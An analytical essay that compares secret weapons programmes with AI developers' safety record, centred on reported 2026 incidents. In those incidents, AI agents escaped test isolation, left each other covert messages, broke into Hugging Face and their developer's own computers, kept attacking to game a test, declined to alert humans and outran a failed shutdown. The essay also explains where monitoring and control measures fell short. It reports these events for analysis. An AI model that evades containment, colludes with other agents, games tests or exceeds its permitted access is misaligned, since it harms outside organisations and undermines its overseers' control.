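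Suppose no amount of spending could bring the risk of disaster below 5 per cent. A company that counts only its own possible loss of $5 billion then faces an average loss of $250 million, and it will build the system if it expects to earn more than that after its other costs. If it counted everyone's loss of $500 billion, the average loss would be $25 billion, and many systems that looked profitable would not be worth building.

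Developers would then have to give up the technology, or at least wait for a remedy, out of self-interest, which is a much bigger step than buying better filters. The weapons record gives little reason to expect that they would. South Africa gave up its bombs and the United States ended its germ weapons programme, but neither did so because it had found that the work could not be made safe.

Waiting may be more worthwhile with AI than with weapons, though. Guest and colleagues mention the view that safety research will become easier once researchers can see what dangerous systems look like and use advanced AI to help. If so, a developer with no close rivals has good reason to delay its most dangerous systems.

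### Are reckless developers too incompetent to be dangerous?

Some people take comfort from the idea that a developer too careless to control a powerful AI would also be too incompetent to build one. Libya's nuclear programme fits this idea well, since some of its equipment was never unpacked.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI reject the idea in the title of *Won't the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent*, a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that cutting corners often helps a company compete. Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests from 2008 to 2015 and remained one of the world's largest carmakers. Boeing managers had known about the flawed flight control system in the 737 MAX and played it down, and two crashes of the plane killed 346 people, but Boeing is still a huge company. They also cite xAI, which won a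 US Defense Department contract in July 2025, at the time of its chatbot Grok's "MechaHitler" posts.

These examples show that a company can be both reckless and successful, but not how often this happens, since few people remember the companies that cut corners and went bankrupt. Volkswagen and Boeing had also built their skills and customer base over decades. The xAI case is more relevant because the company was fairly new and still won an important customer despite its chatbot's public failure.

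The Soviet biological weapons programme is better evidence against the idea. Smithson describes how Trofim Lysenko, a favourite of the leadership who rejected genetics, held back Soviet biology for decades, including the weapons programme. But from the 1970s, the state recruited outstanding scientists from the best universities and rewarded them with good pay, access to special shops and holidays. They did very advanced work in the same programme that caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak. The programme used their skill mainly to make weapons.

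Iraq had far fewer experts and worse containment. A senior scientist told the Iraq Survey Group that from the early 1990s the government chose some candidates for advanced study for their loyalty instead of their ability. This began too late to explain the dangerous rush of 1990, but selecting people this way does make a programme less competent. Even so, Iraq built the Al Hakam plant in about nine months and filled its weapons before the Gulf War. It was also able to hide the work. According to the Middle East Policy Council, Iraq told UN inspectors that the plant made chicken feed and an insecticide, and gave them professionally made samples. The inspectors needed four more years to establish the truth.

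Incompetence protects the world only when it stops a developer from building a powerful system at all. The most dangerous developer is one that can build such a system but can't control it. AI may make it easier than weapons did to have a powerful system without being able to control it. Libya bought nuclear equipment that it could not use, whereas a developer that stole a finished model would need much less skill to run it than its makers needed to build it. Guest and colleagues recommend strong protection for models' weights partly for this reason.

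Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that any team, however careful, could build a superintelligence with today's methods without causing a catastrophe. Many experts are less pessimistic, but a developer that can make AI more capable may still be unable to control it.

### What the record may be missing

Researchers can study only the programmes and accidents they know about. Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* says Western governments learned the full size of the Soviet biological weapons programme only after senior scientists defected in 1989 and 1992. Some of it is still hidden. FAS's *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* quotes the specialists Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, who write that outsiders do not know what has been going on inside three Russian defence ministry sites.

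Hidden accidents make a secret programme look safer than it was, but the record may also make secret programmes in general look more dangerous than they were. Accidents attract attention, so a careful programme is more likely to stay unknown. If there were twenty secret programmes, half of them careful and half careless, accidents might expose eight of the careless ones and two of the careful ones. Outsiders would then think that 80 per cent of secret programmes were careless, when the true figure was 50 per cent.

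Secret weapons programmes become known through disclosures as well as accidents. South Africa announced its own, and defectors revealed much of the Soviet one. The record shows that secretive developers with a strong interest in safety sometimes failed badly, but it can't show how often. Known cases could overstate or understate the failure rate, because nobody knows how many accidents or careful programmes remain hidden.

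The same problem affects comparisons between AI developers. A company that searches its transcripts and publishes what it finds will seem to have more incidents than one that never looks, much as Fort Detrick seems to have had more infections than the Soviet laboratories.

No secret weapons programme is known to have destroyed the government or organisation that ran it. This is weak evidence that self-interest prevents the worst accidents, because very few accidents in these programmes could have done that much damage, however careless people were. The anthrax released at Sverdlovsk, for example, did not threaten leaders about 1,400 kilometres away in Moscow. Distance would not give leaders the same protection from an AI that could copy itself. The record also could not include an accident that killed everyone, because nobody would be left to record it.

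## What AI companies and governments have done

In the summer of 2026, AI systems belonging to several companies broke into other organisations' computers against their developers' wishes. We can use these incidents to test the self-interest argument on AI developers directly, though the evidence is uneven. OpenAI and Anthropic have published a lot about their failures. xAI and most Chinese companies publish much less, and governments reveal almost nothing about the systems they run.

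### Models that only staff use

Internal deployment is a company's use of its own AI system before or without releasing it to the public. A self-interested company has good reason to be careful with an unreleased model, because it is often the company's most capable one and runs where it could reach the company's research, passwords and training computers. But this incentive is weakened because customers don't see the model misbehave and precautions can slow down staff who want to get on with their work.

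The claim that companies often run such models without safeguards comes from a briefing in Washington on 29 September 2026, which Gioino (2026) reported three days later in *'We can't trust them completely'*. Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, told reporters that models inside the laboratories "haven't necessarily gone through a bunch of safety testing" and that the companies had not put internal safeguards in place. The day before, GovAI had published *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, with Chan as lead author and OpenAI's chief scientist as a co-author. But that paper is about the future danger that AI will speed up its own development. Chan made his remarks about safeguards at the briefing and did not tie them to a specific case, so they don't establish how common the practice is. OpenAI and Anthropic have both admitted to running models without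 safeguards in incidents that became public.

Developers sometimes have good reason to switch safeguards off. To find out how much a model could help a criminal hacker, a company has to test it without the filters that make it refuse. A model without filters needs stronger containment and closer monitoring than usual, for the same reason that scientists study live viruses in sealed rooms.

OpenAI seems to have handled another internal model better. According to IT Brief UK, this model kept looking for ways around its limits, and once submitted its results to a public project despite being told to report them only in the company's internal chat. OpenAI cut off access to the model, wrote new tests based on these incidents, improved the model's training and rebuilt parts of its monitoring before restoring limited access. This is how a self-interested developer should behave, though OpenAI also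 had an easy reason to act, since it wanted to use the model and could not do so comfortably until it was fixed.

### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and data. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test of the agents' hacking ability. OpenAI's main account of the incident is *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

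Most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. They were supposed to work separately, without internet access. In May, during training, agents began leaving each other messages in shared software, and one reached the internet. An internal team saw signs of both in late May. In early July, the agents' activity crashed the shared software. Security staff repaired it and allowed the tests to resume, but the people leading the response did not know how much the agents had been communicating.

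By 8 July the agents were back on the internet. Some of their test problems may have had no solution, and agents that got stuck looked for answers on other companies' computers. They broke into Hugging Face over several days. From 13 July they also attacked OpenAI's own research computers, and eventually took full control of one group of them. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an AI agent had broken in. OpenAI's security alarm went off on 19 July, and the next day its staff connected the alarm to the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI made its role public on 21 July.

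The direct damage was limited. Paubox reports that Hugging Face found unauthorised access to some internal datasets and several credentials, but no tampering with its public models. OpenAI was able to stop the agents once it noticed them, so the incident was far less severe than the loss-of-control cases that worry experts most.

The agents' conduct was more alarming than the damage. NPR's *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried* (2026) reports that one agent led the break-in and about 700 others followed. At most six considered alerting a human, and none did. Many already had the answers they needed but wrongly believed that the test would also check how they had found them, so they kept attacking Hugging Face for days without improving their scores.

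OpenAI had a strong interest in preventing the Hugging Face breach, but the warning signs did not reach the right people in time. About seven weeks passed between the first sign and the alarm. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that on-call staff considered the evaluation at one point and decided that it did not need to stop. The leaders of the July response did not know what another team had seen in May, much as Chernobyl's operators did not know what had happened at Leningrad, though there is no sign that anyone at OpenAI withheld the information on purpose. The company now accepts that it should have acted sooner on some of the early signs.

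OpenAI also had a monitoring system that would probably have caught the agents. It checks models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, and it covered many of OpenAI's training runs and most of its internal coding work, but not these tests. OpenAI later ran the system on the records and found that it would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

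OpenAI had switched off the filters to measure what the models could do. That doesn't explain the missing monitors, because staff can watch a test without interfering with it. Cost may be part of the reason. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as running the models being monitored. A developer that spent $500 million on running models in tests would pay roughly another $100 million to monitor them. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest, which is a sensible way to save money, but it misjudged where the risk was.

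The alarm that eventually went off was protecting OpenAI's own computers. It is normal for a company to watch its own network first, but this meant that the agents could attack another company for days before anyone at OpenAI noticed.

### Two pauses and a second escape

OpenAI locked away the research model. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error, with rewards for success) on the latest models it planned to release. It moved staff to safety work, isolated its test computers more strictly and extended its monitoring. Staff who received one of the most serious alerts now had to stop the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false.

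OpenAI's second reason for caution was that it could not rule out a critical level of hacking ability in Astra, its next major model, as it announced on 7 August in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Axios wrote in *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) that this might be the first public example of a leading laboratory slowing down a model because of such concerns. OpenAI described the costs and delays to its research as great. It accepted them without knowing whether its rivals would do the same, which a developer that cared only about speed would not have done.

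But the slowdown was short. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company restarted its largest training run on 28 August. By then it had concluded that Astra did have critical hacking ability, meaning it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human guidance. OpenAI judged its safeguards good enough anyway and released the model on 3 September.

It had some evidence for that judgement. In a new test that tempted models to attack the surrounding computers, the older model GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56 per cent of cases, while Astra never did. That is a large improvement if Astra behaves the same way when it doesn't suspect a test.

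On 20 September another agent escaped. It was supposed to have no internet access but found a way to send questions to a public chatbot, according to *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026). This was much less serious than breaking into a company, but it happened after a month of new precautions, so those precautions were not good enough.

Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that the new monitoring flagged the escape within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown then failed and the model ran for another two and a half hours. Unlike in July, when the people in charge had not known about the danger, in September the company had the warning and a rule requiring staff to stop.

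OpenAI disclosed the escape on 25 September and paused training again, this time also halting internal use of its most capable models. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that training and internal use resumed on 23 October. Before resuming, the company had its strongest models attack the new barriers. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that the results included escapes from isolated computers and new routes to the internet. OpenAI had also tested its defences during the first pause, but an agent still found a gap in September.

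The second pause lasted about four weeks, twice as long as the first. OpenAI clearly changed its conduct after the warnings, and much faster than Mayak did after its early accidents. But OpenAI made the biggest changes only after a failure had become public, and it kept deciding for itself when it was safe to go on.

The public also learned only gradually how much had gone wrong. In a July update to its first statement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that it had found no other activity as severe or as large as the attack on Hugging Face. Kahn reports that the company has since acknowledged dozens more incidents, including some that affected government websites in the United States and Australia and others in which agents leaked ChatGPT users' private images. The July statement may have been accurate, since these incidents may all have been less serious than the attack. But NPR reports that independent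 researchers found further incidents and say OpenAI knew about them and kept quiet.

ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, had called early on for OpenAI to release the details of the attack for others to study and to provide $100 million worth of computing power for cyber defence. If developers had to pay for the harm they cause to others, they would have a stronger selfish reason to prevent it.

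### Anthropic and Meta

Other companies had this problem too. Anthropic's Claude models hacked three companies during tests, and Gioino reports that they too were running without the safety monitoring that Anthropic uses on its public versions. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (Office of Rep. Lieu, 2026) describes a similar case at Meta, whose model got into another organisation's system after an outside testing company set up a test incorrectly. Axios reports that the UK AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models in its own hacking tests.

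Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reports that Anthropic also stopped training unreleased models for several weeks. It cut off most internet traffic from its computing clusters and built a tool to block attempts to escape a test. It had started moving about 150 product engineers to security work in April, before any of the summer's incidents became public. Those engineers could have been working on products, so this is good evidence that a company will give up product work for security without waiting for a scandal.

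Nolan notes that both companies were reportedly preparing to go public at valuations of around a trillion dollars. This could have made them more careful or less careful, because investors might avoid a company whose agents attack strangers but also want the best model on the market. Nolan suggests that the two companies were competing to look attentive to safety without slowing down so much that they lost customers.

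### The calls to slow down

More than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help create a way to slow AI development if necessary. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed it, and both companies endorsed it within hours. By late September the heads of both companies had called for a slowdown, according to Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026).

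Self-interest could explain these calls. In the race models, a company that fears disaster may still race if it expects its rivals to, so it has a selfish reason to want a rule that slows everyone. Amodei may also fear for other people, and outsiders cannot tell how much each motive influences him.

A less flattering explanation is that a company gains credit by calling for a slowdown it doesn't expect to happen. Ben Goertzel took roughly this view in the title of his September essay, calling Amodei's slowdown "precalculatedly abortive". But both companies paused some training on their own, which involved some sacrifice whether or not anyone followed.

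Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a non-profit working on AI standards, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step. But he wanted slowdowns that outsiders could predict and verify, and he thought serious preventive controls still seemed to be missing. Verification also affects self-interest, because a company that can't check whether its rivals have paused has less reason to prolong its own pause.

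### Letting outsiders look

OpenAI let three researchers from the safety groups METR and Redwood Research investigate the Hugging Face attack. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) write in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they spent a total of six days on the company's premises. They also state that, apart from exceptions they point out, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They would have been a poor choice for a company that wanted only a favourable report. Cotra later wrote that the attack felt more than halfway to a full AI takeover, compared with the incidents of six months earlier.

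OpenAI still decided what the investigators could examine. The investigation covered 26 June to 13 July, or 7 to 13 July according to Fortune (2026), and ended on the day the agents began their main attack on OpenAI's own computers. Daniel Kokotajlo and other researchers told NPR that this attack was much more concerning than the one on Hugging Face, because agents that control an AI company's computers might be able to interfere with the company's efforts to control them. NPR found that OpenAI had given very few details about the attack on its own computers.

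The amount of material was another obstacle, because the investigators had only six days to understand what hundreds of agents did over several weeks. *Behind the Curtain* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes them as saying that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

Both companies later agreed to more lasting access. In *An update on independent evaluators*, published on 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR staff would have access much like that of its own employees. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto their reports. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors who would work inside the company. They can publish independently, although OpenAI may remove confidential information and ask for delays.

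OpenAI's decision to invite in Transluce, a group that keeps finding its mistakes, suggests that OpenAI really wants to know about them. In September, Transluce had published evidence that agents apparently belonging to OpenAI had tried to hack a US Department of Education website and possibly a cryptocurrency exchange. OpenAI had not confirmed either claim at the time.

These assessors resemble the US Navy's submarine safety inspectors in that their careers don't depend on the company's deadlines. The navy's inspectors can stop a submarine from going to sea, but neither announcement gives an assessor the power to stop a training run. The arrangements are also too new to show what happens when an assessor wants to publish something that would seriously hurt the company.

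### Staff who left

When Jacob Coxon, the researcher in Goertzel's essay, resigned from Anthropic in September, he accused both it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Neither company responded to NPR's request for comment. But Coxon also thought that shocks such as the Hugging Face attack had made an agreement between American labs more likely.

By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also left and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and slows down when it needs to, according to Digital Market Reports. Its two pauses support the claim that it slows down when needed. But Robinson was well placed to see what the company did with its own safety findings, and a pause doesn't necessarily change the culture he criticized.

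OpenAI also fired three employees around the same time. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang believe the company punished them for speaking out about safety or for working with outside researchers. OpenAI denies this and says they mishandled sensitive information.

Outsiders can't tell who is right, and both accounts could be partly true. A company with valuable secrets has to enforce its confidentiality rules. But even fair dismissals may make other employees more reluctant to report a problem or discuss it with an outside expert. OpenAI had just learned that warnings were not reaching the people who needed them, so it had a selfish reason not to discourage employees from speaking up.

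### Companies that publish less

Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. These documents set out what dangers a developer will test for and what it will do if it finds them. They note that most risk management of this kind is still voluntary, so a developer can generally publish a vague framework or none at all.

Elon Musk's xAI published a *Risk Management Framework* in August 2025 that covers loss of control. It relies partly on a test called MASK, which checks whether a model will contradict its own beliefs under pressure. Under the framework, xAI would release a model only if it was dishonest less than half the time on this test. Publishing the limit lets outsiders criticise it, but such a loose limit does not suggest great care.

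The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit led by Max Tegmark, grades AI companies on safety. Its December 2025 *AI Safety Index* gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. xAI, Meta and the Chinese companies Z.ai and DeepSeek got a D, and Alibaba did slightly worse. No company scored above a D on its plans for preventing the most extreme dangers, including loss of control.

These grades came out before the incidents of 2026, and they depend heavily on what companies disclose. OpenAI ranked near the top, yet its agents carried out the worst known attack seven months later. That doesn't mean DeepSeek was safer, because outsiders might not have found out about a similar but smaller attack by its agents.

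In September 2025 the South China Morning Post reported, citing an unnamed source, that DeepSeek had tested its models for dangers such as copying themselves and carrying out cyberattacks. The company had not published the results. If the report is right, a low grade for transparency would not mean that DeepSeek had done no safety work. But one anonymous source is weak evidence, and a test does little good if the developer ignores the result.

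DeepSeek is more open than OpenAI or Anthropic in another way, because it lets anyone download the weights of its main models. Outside researchers can therefore test these models without asking permission, though they have no more access to DeepSeek's unreleased models than to those of other companies. But once DeepSeek releases a model, it gives up one of the most basic control measures, because it cannot switch off or correct copies that other people run.

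The public record is not enough to show that xAI or the Chinese laboratories take less care than OpenAI and Anthropic, although some of them probably do. The American incidents show that publishing a framework does not guarantee care. OpenAI had a detailed framework and good monitoring tools but still left the monitors off in the tests that went wrong.

### What China's rules cover

The Chinese government has recognised loss of control as a danger. In 2024 a national standards committee published the *AI Safety Governance Framework*, which warns that AI might one day acquire resources on its own, copy itself and try to take control from humans. The committee's September 2025 revision made preventing loss of control a guiding principle. The framework is more explicit about this danger than most official American documents, but companies don't have to follow it.

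China's binding 2023 measures on generative AI require it to uphold "core socialist values". They apply to services offered to the public in China and exempt models that companies develop and use without offering them to the public. The rules therefore cover a public chatbot that might embarrass the Communist Party, but may not cover a much more capable model used inside the laboratory.

The measures mainly reflect fear for the regime, although they also protect the public from harms such as fraud and misuse of personal data. The framework's warnings about loss of control seem closer to fear for everyone, including the leaders. If Chinese leaders considered that danger urgent, they would probably have imposed binding rules on internal models too. But they may have given companies private instructions, since the party can compel a Chinese company to act without a published law.

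### Washington and the talks with Beijing

American companies have also had a lot of freedom, though VandeHei and Allen slightly overstate it when they write that the companies are racing ahead with no required oversight and decide for themselves when to report worrying behaviour. A California law in force since January 2026 requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, report critical incidents and send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. But the developers make those assessments themselves, and no federal agency had to approve the restart of OpenAI's training.

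President Trump has openly explained why he has not done more. In September 2026, he met President Xi and agreed to share information on AI dangers and coordinate efforts to keep the technology safe. Condon reports that Trump considers fears about AI overblown, and that he later told reporters the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because it was leading China by a lot. Trump therefore feared a rival more than he feared the technology, even in the week when OpenAI paused for the second time.

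A large lead should make it easier to slow down, because in most race models the leader can take more safety precautions when its rival is far behind. Trump's argument makes more sense if he expects the lead to shrink quickly or thinks a slowdown would bring few benefits.

The two presidents met again in Shenzhen in November. In its account of the talks, China said that both countries should keep AI "always under human control". The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. President Biden and Xi had already agreed in November 2024 that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

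Such statements are easy for a leader to make and probably sincere, because he gives up no power by promising that people like him will stay in charge. Fear for the regime, fear for the public and fear of a rival's runaway system give both leaders reasons to want human control. It is less clear whether either government would accept a delay or an inspection to get it, and neither has publicly committed to one.

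Sharing information is a more practical step. Each country would benefit if the other learned about an accident in time to avoid repeating it. American officials once hoped the Soviets would copy their warhead locks for a similar reason. But a warning about an escaped AI could also reveal how capable it was. Such warnings will do little good if the two governments exchange them only when the press already knows about the incident.

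### Military and secret projects

Armed forces have a selfish reason to want systems that obey them. A 2023 Pentagon directive required autonomous weapons to let commanders exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. For *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University reviewed dozens of Chinese journal articles and found that Chinese military experts doubted whether AI systems were trustworthy enough for war. They seem to worry mainly about losing battles or starting one by accident, so their concern may not extend to a system that works well for years before it fails.

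Much less is public about how these systems work in practice. In 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. That year Anthropic announced that it had built versions of Claude for classified work that were less likely to refuse when handling secret material. Spy agencies need models that will read their files, and Anthropic said these models had gone through its usual safety testing. But outside researchers can't look for failures on a classified network as Transluce did on the internet, and nobody has published a record of incidents there.

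Public evidence doesn't show whether any government is secretly building a system as powerful as those of the leading companies, or how carefully. Such a project would need a lot of computing power, which is hard to hide, but a government could run it inside a data centre that outsiders think has another purpose. We can infer almost nothing from the lack of reported accidents. OpenAI took about seven weeks to grasp what its agents were doing, and the public learned of it partly because the agents had attacked a company that announced the break-in. If agents in a secret military laboratory attacked only the laboratory's own computers, nobody outside would have any reason to hear about it.
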